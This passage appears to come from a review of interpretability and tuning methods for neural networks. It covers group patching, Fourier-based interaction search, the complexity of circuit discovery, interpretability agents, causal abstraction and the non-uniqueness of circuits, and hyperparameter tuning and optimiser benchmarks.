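Researchers can also patch a group of components at once and test smaller parts of it only if the group has a large effect. If one component in a million matters, patching 1,000 groups of 1,000 and then each member of the group that has an effect takes 2,000 runs. Patching two halves and repeatedly splitting the half that has an effect takes about 40.

This assumes that a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects. If those effects cancel out, researchers won't examine the members individually. For a single pair of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend fixed groups as an alternative to attribution patching when the components are large, such as whole layers, because replacing a large component is less likely to have a linear effect.

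They also use random groups to check what attribution patching has missed. They patch random subsets of the components it left off its list, and compare the average effect of subsets with and without a given component. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the effect of any omitted component. This limit is more useful than knowing only that the method usually works, but it again assumes that effects roughly add up, so it is unreliable when components can compensate for each other.

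### Searching for a few interactions

A researcher can assume that there are only a few strong interactions, instead of assuming that there are none. *SPEX* (Kang et al., 2025) uses this assumption to look for interactions between parts of the input.

Let f(S) be the model's output when only the features in S are present. For n features, we can always write it as

f(S) = sum over all groups T of F(T) × (−1)^(number of features in both S and T)

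where F(T) is a fixed number for each of the 2ⁿ groups, called a Fourier coefficient. For the sentiment model that scored an empty text 0, "not" −0.4, "bad" −0.8 and "not bad" +0.5, the coefficients are −0.175 for the empty group, −0.225 for "not", −0.025 for "bad" and +0.425 for the pair. To get the score of "bad" alone, we reverse the sign of every coefficient whose group contains "bad" and leave the others as they are:

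−0.175 − 0.225 + 0.025 − 0.425 = −0.8

The coefficient for the pair is the largest. Without it, the best choice of one number per word explains only 22% of the variation between the four scores.

A long text has too many coefficients to measure one by one. 100 features form about 79 million groups of up to five. But if nearly all the coefficients are close to zero, a carefully chosen set of deletions can identify the large ones, much as removing random sets of heads identified one pair among 10,296. *SPEX* needs about 20,000 runs of the model for this. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between the three sentences people had marked as relevant.

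Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold by making one more assumption, that a strong interaction between several features usually comes with strong interactions between fewer of them. They checked this on 20 inputs from two tasks. For each of the strongest interactions, they dropped one feature at a time and looked at whether the remaining group was also among the strongest. On average it was in more than 80% of cases. Their method has four steps:

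1. Delete random parts of the input and record the model's output, many times over.
2. Fit a set of small decision trees that predict the output from which parts are present.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients, which takes no further runs of the model.
4. Keep only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in their tests.

Decision trees suit the assumption because they build up a combination one feature at a time. The time needed falls by less than the number of runs, to about a third for a small sentiment model and a fifth for a larger model that matches images with captions. In the most thorough tests, a 256-word film review still took 16,384 runs.

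Butler and colleagues tested the resulting descriptions on 1,000 new random deletions for each input. The descriptions predicted the outputs about 15 to 25% better than the best descriptions with one number per feature. SHAP's predictions were worse than always guessing the average output. This is progress at the second grade of understanding, because about 200 numbers predict the results of deletions that nobody has tried. However, each review requires a new set of numbers.

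They applied the same method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They set random groups of heads to zero within three neighbouring layers (96 heads) at a time and measured the model's accuracy on American history questions. They then used the coefficients to choose which heads to remove. The model stayed more accurate than when they chose heads by their separate effects or took the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions between heads in the same layer were much more important in the later layers. But zeroing many heads at once pushes the model off-distribution, so some of these interactions may not exist in the intact model.

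Deleting a random half of the heads, many times over, can reveal a backup that single deletions miss. If either of two heads can produce a behaviour, about half of the trials remove the first head, and in those trials removing the second has a visible effect. Larger backup groups are harder to detect. If any one of ten heads is enough, a random half includes all ten only about once in 1,024 trials, so we need about 3,000 trials to be fairly sure of seeing the behaviour fail once.

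The method also fails when a large group of features interacts but its smaller subgroups do not. Suppose an output depends only on whether the number of features present is odd or even. Any smaller group of features then has no effect on average, so the decision trees have no signal to start from. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their trees do badly on such functions. Nobody knows how often trained networks contain them, and this method is poorly suited to finding out because it assumes they are rare.

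### The smallest circuit

Finding strong interactions is still easier than finding the smallest circuit that produces a behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied how the difficulty of such problems grows with the size of a multi-layer perceptron, a network that consists only of layers of neurons.

A typical question is whether some circuit with at most k neurons gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, because we can run it and compare the outputs. Finding one takes much longer. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many questions of this kind are NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, since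 a fast method for one NP-complete problem would lead to fast methods for all of them.

Finding a circuit that matches the network on every input is harder still. Even checking such a circuit is difficult, because a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of them, and one mismatch rules the circuit out. For some questions, Adolfi and colleagues also prove that no fast method can guarantee even an approximately correct answer, under the usual assumptions about NP-complete problems.

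Some less demanding kinds of circuit are easy to find. A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron it can't do so without. In a network of 1,000 neurons, binary search can find one in about ten tests. The neurons are first listed in any order. The full list reproduces the output and an empty list doesn't, so if neurons are removed one at a time from the end, some removal must make the list stop reproducing the output. Testing the first 500 neurons shows which half of the list to search for such a neuron, and repeated halving finds it. The resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing, so it may not give a short explanation, and a different order may produce a completely different circuit.

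The hardness results apply to the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works on every possible network, including ones built to encode a difficult logic puzzle. Training might produce only networks with more convenient structure. Similarly, programs that solve logic puzzles routinely handle large practical cases of an NP-complete problem, because those cases are far from the worst. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against trained networks being this convenient for finding circuits. The success of ProxySPEX is some evidence on the other side, since it shows that trained models have structure that a search can exploit, but ProxySPEX does not guarantee that the strong interactions it finds form the smallest set. A researcher who publishes a circuit can therefore show that it works, but will rarely be able to show that no smaller or quite different circuit works equally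 well.

### Agents that choose the experiments

People usually search for mechanisms by forming a hypothesis and testing what it implies, rather than by trying combinations in order. This takes few experiments but a lot of skilled labour. Several groups have tried to give this work to AI agents, which are language models that can run code and decide what to do next.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits that researchers had already explained. For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments such as activation patching on prompts it had written, and revised its hypotheses based on the results. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component, 6,382 in total. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but no more consistently than when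 the same model worked in a single pass from a fixed set of results, without choosing experiments.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published circuits, so a correct explanation might not have come from the experiments. The published explanations can also be wrong. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 pieces of ordinary text, it gave most of its attention to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

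In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided the memorisation problem by using 84 small transformers already trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by ablation or patching. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries another. The table gives HyVE's results with four underlying language models.

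| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category for the component | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Score for the description of its role (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components belong to just one of the five categories, so always choosing that category would score 44%. The description scores are a better test, and the best agent earned only 0.59 on them. The stronger models usually started from sensible hypotheses and more often failed when testing them, because their plans were incomplete, their code was faulty or they didn't reach a conclusion. Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B,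 which nobody had trained to follow a known program. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE explained eight of the ten components correctly.

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) report that agents using repeated testing produced sharper explanations of individual features in Gemma 2 models than one-pass labelling did. Their system also searches for features by comparing activations on sets of prompts it has generated.

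Haklay's and Khan's agents save labour, but they don't yet solve the problem of having too many possible perturbations to test. Both start with a circuit that someone else has found and study its components one at a time. An agent would help more if it could identify which combinations were worth testing. Fakhar and Hilgetag did this by hand in the Space Invaders network. After seeing that two of its links opposed each other, they had a reason to cut those two together without first trying all the other pairs.

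## From measured effects to an explanation

Someone could run every experiment on a system and still not find out how it works. Jonas and Kording made the strongest case for this with the MOS 6502, the processor in several early home computers. They simulated every transistor, so they could change any part and record everything. Engineers already know how the chip works, so it was easy to judge whether the experiments had shown this.

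### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time by forcing each permanently on. Each time, they tried to start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a game as broken if the chip never drew the game's first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

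(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

If disabling a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, a researcher might call it a Donkey Kong transistor. That name would be wrong even though the measurement is correct, because transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Suppose the transistor helps carry a one from the fourth binary digit of a sum to the fifth. Forcing it on makes the chip carry every time, which spoils any sum that shouldn't carry there. If only Donkey Kong needs such a sum before its first frame, only Donkey Kong fails to start. An untested fourth game might also fail, and Space Invaders might go wrong a minute into play. A researcher makes the same inference by ablating an attention head, seeing accuracy fall on one task out of three, and naming the head after that task.

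Jonas and Kording concede that disabling transistors could have given more meaningful results if the behaviour they chose had been a single arithmetic operation, repeated. In the invented example, 1 + 2 would come to 19 because the false carry adds 16, but 9 + 9 would still come to 18 because that sum carries anyway. Anyone who knew binary could work out what the transistor does from a few such errors.

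They also write that a correct hypothesis about the chip's structure would have been reasonably easy to test. If they had known the chip contains adders, they could have looked for them.

Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, similarly recommends experiments that test specific hypotheses about mechanisms and could prove them wrong. In his story, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer and finds that the ones without a proper picture all have damaged video cards. Her colleagues learn to diagnose broken disk controllers. These diagnoses are useful, but none of the researchers can explain how a computer works.

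### Testing a stated hypothesis

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, do this for neural networks. Their main example is a network that receives three digits, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. The test has three steps:

1. **State an algorithm.** The network first computes s = x + y, then adds z.
2. **Propose a location.** Some group of activations, L, holds s.
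3. **Swap and compare.** Run the network on two inputs, copy L from the second run into the first, and check whether the output is what the algorithm would give with the same swap.

For the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), the swap changes s from 3 to 9, so the algorithm's answer changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. The network should also output 12.

Geiger and colleagues call the swap an interchange intervention. It is the same operation as activation patching, except that the hypothesis specifies the exact output for every pair of inputs before anyone runs the network. If every intervention on the algorithm has a matching intervention on the network, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

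A single match proves little, as the table shows for several things that L might hold.

| What L holds | Output after a swap with (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap with (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| Only x | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Swapping in values from (4, 5, 6) doesn't distinguish the three sums, because each digit is 3 higher than in (1, 2, 3), but swapping in values from (4, 6, 9) does, because the digits rise by different amounts. Geiger and colleagues require a match for every ordered pair of inputs, here a million pairs.

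Even a million matches would show only what the rest of the network gets from L, not whether x and y have already been added there. If L held only copies of x and y, and later layers added them, every swap would give the same result as if L held their sum. Comparing L's activations would help, since a location that holds only the sum has the same activation for 1 + 2 as for 0 + 3.

Real networks rarely match a simple algorithm on every pair, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted output. Geiger and colleagues instead looked for the largest set of examples on which every swap worked. They studied a version of the language model BERT that labels one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". They tested the model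 against an algorithm that compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results.

For almost every step of the algorithm tested, the researchers found a location in BERT where swaps matched the algorithm on a substantial number of the 1,000 examples. The sets of matching examples were much smaller for an older kind of network, which got 46% of answers right compared with BERT's 88%. But the researchers used the outcomes of the swaps to select these examples, so we can't predict from the result which new sentences BERT will follow the algorithm on.

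Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a quantity from activations, found information about the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location tested. Swaps showed that this information affected the answer at only a few of them. Swaps can also reject a proposed algorithm for a network that makes no mistakes. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network with perfect accuracy whose outputs after some swaps differ from those of the proposed algorithm.

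Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety lab Redwood Research introduced in 2022, instead tests a prediction that the output will stay the same. The experimenter replaces activations with others that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true. If L holds only x + y, replacing its activation for (1, 2, 3) with its activation for (0, 3, 8) should leave the output at 6, because both sums are 3. If L actually held x, the output would be 0 + 2 + 3 = 5.

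The full method makes such replacements throughout the network at once. Anything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant gets activations from arbitrary inputs. The experimenter then measures how much of its performance the network retains.

A hypothesis that treats every detail of every activation as relevant allows no replacements, so it always passes. A good score therefore means little unless the hypothesis treats many of those details as irrelevant.

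### Forty-five thousand accounts of one small network

Several incompatible hypotheses can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to check every possible circuit, so they ran each one with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

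They then tried to interpret every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from only two algorithms and searched for matching locations. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

An invented neuron shows how one circuit can have several interpretations.

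| Inputs | Activation |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.9 |

The neuron computes OR if we count activations above 0.3 as a 1, and AND if we set the cut-off at 0.7. We could check whether later neurons treat 0.5 more like 0.1 or more like 0.9, but their activations may also allow more than one cut-off.

The problem got worse as the networks grew. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the improvement stopped at about four.

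These results depend on tiny networks, tasks with only a handful of distinct inputs, and a requirement that every interpretation consist of logic gates. In the invented example, the best description of the neuron's activation is 0.1 plus 0.4 times the sum of the inputs, rather than AND or OR. This formula also predicts what the neuron does with an input of 0.5. Some of the 85 circuits may also be real alternatives, since a network with a backup contains two circuits that each work alone.

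Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is to accept many explanations as long as they help us predict and control the network's behaviour. Another is to require more of each explanation, such as a justification for leaving out the rest of the network. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit is enough, because one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different account. They concede that larger networks might not have the problem, but think anyone who believes this should show why.

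### Different circuits in language models

Larger networks have many circuits for one task, but the differences between them may not matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a copying task, in which the model has to continue "A B C D … A B C" with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands in the training text, added a mixed condition, and ran an automated circuit search three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

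The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found for only one frequency band also helped with the others. In all models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations were also interchangeable when swapped between bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many equivalent circuits.

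To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Ablations had already shown that six of these models used different components for copying and for answering from memory, and the tests detected this difference.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis itself and reports the opposite result, that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the tokens but kept the search method fixed, and changing the method could well have larger effects. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of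 its answer and less so when it was confident.

A narrower question can have a unique answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer in the two-name IOI task. They copied the heads' activations from a donor prompt and counted a success if the output followed the donor. In each of five models that had GPT-2 small's architecture and differed only in their seeds, exactly one pair of heads passed. GPT-2 small itself needed three heads. But the size of the smallest set depends on the success rate required. At 95%, some of the five models need two heads and others three.

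He and colleagues also calculate how many experiments a claim needs. If D is the information that each trial gives, on average, against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false, and α is the accepted risk of error, then

number of trials ≥ log(1/α) / D

Suppose we claim that swapping a certain pair of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, and accept a 5% risk of error. If the true rate is 99%, D is 0.071 and we need at least 42 trials on average. If the true rate is 91%, D is 0.00057 and we need about 5,200. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough. This happens when we observe only the outputs of two networks that produce the same outputs by different mechanisms. For one such pair, recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials.

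Researchers established 220 of the 223 claims they tested about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. For 89% of claims, the number of interventions fell within the range they had registered in advance. This is much better evidence than a circuit diagram with no error rate. However, a claim that two heads carry an answer locates the answer without explaining how the heads find it.

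### When the translation does the work

A network may spread a variable over many neurons. To find it, researchers convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap one coordinate and convert back. Most use only linear transformations, such as rotations, but the formal theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) allows any reversible one.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test worthless. With unrestricted translations, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, on five assumptions:

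- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer has a different activation for every input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Since the activation identifies the input, a complicated enough translation can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would output and choose an activation that makes the network produce that output. The translation then does the computation that we attribute to the network.

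In practice, even the last assumption was unnecessary. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for the IOI task on Pythia models with random weights and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. With linear translations, accuracy came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

However, the proof shows only that a suitable translation exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested the learned translations on names that were not in the training data, accuracy was low. A translation that captured a real variable should work for any name, so they think generalisation should play a crucial role in such tests.

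The other obvious answer is to allow only linear translations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also concludes that some restriction is necessary, because otherwise any circuit with superfluous parts counts as equivalent to any other. But some networks seem to store information non-linearly, and a linear search could miss it. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. They also note that their linear translations sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy, so linearity doesn't fully prevent the translation from learning the task.

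A linear swap can mislead in another way, which Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described in 2023. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is −1 for one kind of input and 1 for another, but later layers read only the second, which is always 0. If we replace the part of (−1, 0) along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the corresponding part of (1, 0), we get (0, 1). Changing the second number changes the output, so the diagonal direction appears to carry the difference between the two kinds of input, even though the network never uses that direction in normal operation.

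Copying the whole activation exposes the illusion here. It turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0), and the output stays the same.

Méloux and colleagues report that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued in reply, among other things, that such explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate behaviour. In the example, the diagonal direction does give control over the output. But someone who believed that the network uses that direction to distinguish the inputs would wrongly expect that copying the whole activation would also change the output.

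### Networks with known mechanisms

Researchers can test a method on a network whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, a compiler Google DeepMind released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which component performs each step and can check whether the method finds it.

Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on an ordinary model. As a compromise, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposes training a network while also requiring it to match a chosen algorithm after interchange interventions. The small transformers that Khan and colleagues gave their agent also follow known programs.

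Jonas and Kording suggest using their chip in the same way, to test methods. A method that can't explain a simple processor is unlikely to explain a brain. The test is more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them.

For ordinary language models, nobody knows the correct circuit, so benchmarks mostly measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a version of the gradient-based method EAP-IG has the best average performance on the MIB benchmark, and that related methods are competitive. But Li and Subramani's comparison of EAP-IG with RelP showed that a high score isn't evidence of having found the only circuit.

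A circuit's score also depends on which connections the researchers leave in place. If a circuit contains a connection from head A to head B, they can keep only that connection, or keep all of A's connections to later components. The second option raised the accuracy of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits by up to 85 percentage points, so much of a published circuit's score may come from connections that aren't in the circuit.

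### What-if answers and mechanisms

How serious these problems are depends partly on what an explanation is for. Interventionists, following Woodward, see an explanation as a well-organised body of answers to what-if questions. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* applies this view to networks, where having a particular causal structure means satisfying certain statements about what would happen under interventions. For an interventionist, the list of disabled transistors is a poor explanation because it covers only one kind of damage and three games, with no rule for extending it to a fourth game.

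Other philosophers and scientists say an explanation must describe a mechanism. Craver asks for the parts and how they are organised, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a good explanation should compress what it explains. Brown borrows the physicist Richard Feynman's test that if we can't recreate something, perhaps we haven't understood it. With a table of what every combination of transistor failures does to every game, we could answer a vast number of what-if questions, as we could with a network's file of weights, but nobody could use the table to design another chip.

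An interventionist can reply that the table isn't well organised, and that knowing about adders would organise it. The two positions are close on this point.

The goal of prediction and control differs more from the goal of finding the mechanism when several explanations fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If we only want prediction and control, we don't have to choose between explanations. Someone who wants the mechanism may accept two descriptions of one process, but not two conflicting explanations, such as one in which a neuron computes AND and another in which the same neuron computes OR instead.

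An account that correctly predicts the effects of perturbations not used to build it should satisfy both interventionists and people who want a mechanism. It answers new what-if questions, as interventionists require. Its correct predictions are also evidence that the proposed parts do what the account claims, because a wrong account is unlikely to keep predicting correctly as the experiments change.

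The predictions must come from a short explanation. Otherwise, a second neural network trained on the results of thousands of perturbations would also count as an explanation. The predictions should cover activations inside the network as well as its output. The new perturbations must also differ in kind from the old ones. For example, Sutter and colleagues' translations worked on new sentences with familiar names and failed only when the names were new.

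The chip allows a test like this. Someone who thinks a transistor handles the carry from the fourth binary digit could read the code of a game that nobody has tried and find the first sum that shouldn't carry there. They could then predict, before running the game with the transistor forced on, that this sum will come out 16 too high.

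## Routine tuning of hyperparameters and optimisers

Engineers routinely tune neural networks without trying to explain anything. Before a long training run, they try out learning rates, batch sizes (the number of examples in each step) and optimisers until they find a combination that scores well. People who do a lot of tuning learn which settings work, but it is much less clear that they learn anything about the networks.

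### What a sweep does

*Are hyperparameters vibes?* (Formánek, 2025) quotes a list of hyperparameters by the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht, which starts with the number of units in each layer and ends with the random seed and the bugs in the code. Recht sums up hyperparameters as "just vibes".

A search over hyperparameters, or sweep, goes like this:

1. Choose some combinations of settings.
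2. Train a new network from scratch with each combination.
3. Score every network on data held back from training.
4. Keep the settings with the best score.

Ten hyperparameters with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. If each training run took an hour, one machine would need about 1,100 years to try them all. In practice people try a few dozen or a few hundred and rely on experience for the rest.

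Ablating an attention head leaves the network's other weights unchanged. Changing the learning rate alters training from the first step, so practically every weight ends up different, and neuron 300 in one trained network need not correspond to neuron 300 in the other. A hyperparameter sweep therefore can't show which component is responsible for a better score, though it can show that the hyperparameter affects the result of training if the difference is larger than a new seed would produce.

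The search also picks settings by their score, without testing why they score well. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the seed moves each result by a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the 20 will then score about 81.9% on average. The engineer keeps that setting and may well come up with a reason why it is better, but a second run with a new seed would probably score near 80%.

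Formánek also discusses the "no free lunch" theorems, which concern what a search can reveal about settings nobody has tried. Suppose a setting has three possible values, and each either works or fails. If the first works and the second fails, the third could still do either. Averaged over all conceivable patterns of success and failure, no search method beats any other. Tuning succeeds because real networks respond to their settings more regularly than that. Describing this regularity would provide part of an explanation, but a sweep can find a good setting without anyone describing it.

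### Alchemy and plant breeding

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, compared machine learning to alchemy in a speech accepting a prize at the NIPS conference. He granted that alchemists had produced useful things, including advances in metallurgy and glass-making, but he worried that engineers were building systems for purposes such as health care using tricks that nobody could explain. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, replied that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineering often comes before theory, as telescopes came before a theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics.

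LeCun's reply is a good defence of building things that nobody fully understands, but he concedes that the understanding comes later and from other work. For example, people did not develop thermodynamics just by keeping the steam engines that ran best.

One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training and often speeds it up. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) also uses this example. The paper that introduced the method credited its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", roughly the drift of activations during training, but never specified how to measure it. Another paper then repeated the explanation as "well-known", although some later work suggests that it may be wrong. The method improves training whether or not the explanation is right, so its good results couldn't reveal an error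 in the explanation.

Tuning is more like plant breeding than alchemy. A breeder grows many varieties, keeps the ones with the best yield and repeats, without needing to know what the genes do. In the discussion under *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, one commenter puts trained networks in the same category as plant cultivars and most drugs, because nobody can straightforwardly say why they behave as they do. Bridges and the Linux kernel are in the category of things people can explain. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane didn't work out its main mechanism until 1971.

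Another commenter objects that this understates what developers know. He argues that they can change a model's behaviour in fairly predictable ways by changing its training, just as engineers can redesign a rocket even though nobody can steer its exhaust after ignition. For example, he says that every language model that plays chess well has had a lot of chess in its training data. This knowledge helps developers predict a model's behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the model works, just as plant breeders can predict the results of breeding without knowing how the plant works.

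Trial and error does more harm when people draw the wrong lesson from it. In *Winner's Curse?*, Sculley and colleagues (2018) warned that rigour in machine learning was not keeping pace with new results. Lipton and Steinhardt complain that researchers often propose several changes at once and never check which of them produced the improvement. They cite work by Melis and colleagues on language models, which found that a series of gains credited to new network designs came from better tuning. With equal tuning, the best results came from the LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997.

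*Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) adds that this kind of mistake is easier to make when improvements are smaller, because differences in results between seeds, computers and codebases can then be as large as the improvement.

### The setting that Adam's critics left alone

The best-documented cases involve optimisers. In 2017 Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam and similar methods produced image classifiers with worse test accuracy than plain gradient descent did. To explain this, they offered a simple problem on which such methods provably find worse solutions. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, traced the result to a setting that Wilson and colleagues had not tuned.

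Leaving out some corrections, Adam changes each weight by

−α · m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. The number ε was there only to prevent division by zero, and most people left it at 0.00000001.

Suppose √v is 0.01 for one weight and 1 for another. With the usual ε, Adam divides by about 0.01 and 1, so it takes relatively larger steps for the first weight. With ε = 1,000, it divides by 1,000.01 and 1,001, which are nearly equal. If we also make α 1,000 times larger, Adam behaves almost exactly like momentum, an older method that uses only m. Adam therefore includes momentum as a special case, so with enough tuning it can't do worse than momentum.

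That follows from arithmetic. Choi and colleagues tested whether a realistic amount of tuning is enough. When they tuned only the learning rate, they reproduced the published result that Adam did worse. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimisers reached nearly the same test error. They repeated the test on a 2019 benchmark by Schneider and colleagues, in which plain gradient descent had beaten Adam on text from *War and Peace*. With every setting tuned, Adam did best and plain gradient descent did worst.

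Across four tasks, the best values of Adam's ε spanned ten orders of magnitude. Researchers had used the theory that Adam finds worse solutions to explain a difference that depended on leaving ε untuned.

### Claims of double speed

The problem continued after the 2010s. AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay), has long been the standard optimiser for language models. Many papers have claimed that a new optimiser trains these models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these new optimisers with AdamW and tuned all eleven separately.

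The researchers changed one hyperparameter at a time, tried every value on a list, and kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing improved. In one example with AdamW, a longer warm-up (the period during which the learning rate rises to its full value) lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch size lowered it to 3.263.

The speed-up is the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss as a new optimiser, divided by the amount the new optimiser used. If the new optimiser used 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 14 billion, the speed-up is 1.4.

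| Comparison | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| New optimisers against AdamW, as claimed | mostly 1.4 to 2 |
| AdamW with a better learning rate against a commonly used AdamW baseline | up to 2 |
| Best new optimisers against tuned AdamW, 0.1 billion parameters | up to 1.4 |
| Best new optimisers against tuned AdamW, 1.2 billion parameters | about 1.1 |

The second row most weakens the case for the new optimisers, because changing one hyperparameter in the old recipe gave as large a gain as was claimed for most of them. Comparing optimisers at the same settings is also unfair, because they need different ones. The best weight decay, for example, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a similar method.

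But the result in the last row may be partly due to tuning. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that Muon and two related optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Large models take too much compute to tune thoroughly, so the researchers tuned a small one and used rules to adjust its settings for the others.

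The main rule for Adam is that the learning rate has to be proportional to 1/d, where d is the number of inputs to a layer, to keep the change in the layer's outputs constant as d grows. Each output is a sum over the d inputs, and Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate. These changes tend to push the output in the same direction, so at a fixed learning rate the total change grows in proportion to d. Muon normalises each weight matrix's update as a whole. Its best learning rate for a square matrix should stay the same at any width.

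If we double the width of the network, we should therefore halve Adam's learning rate and leave Muon's unchanged in the square layers. If we halve both, Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow. When Qiu and colleagues scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay as suits AdamW, Muon's speed-up fell below 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters.

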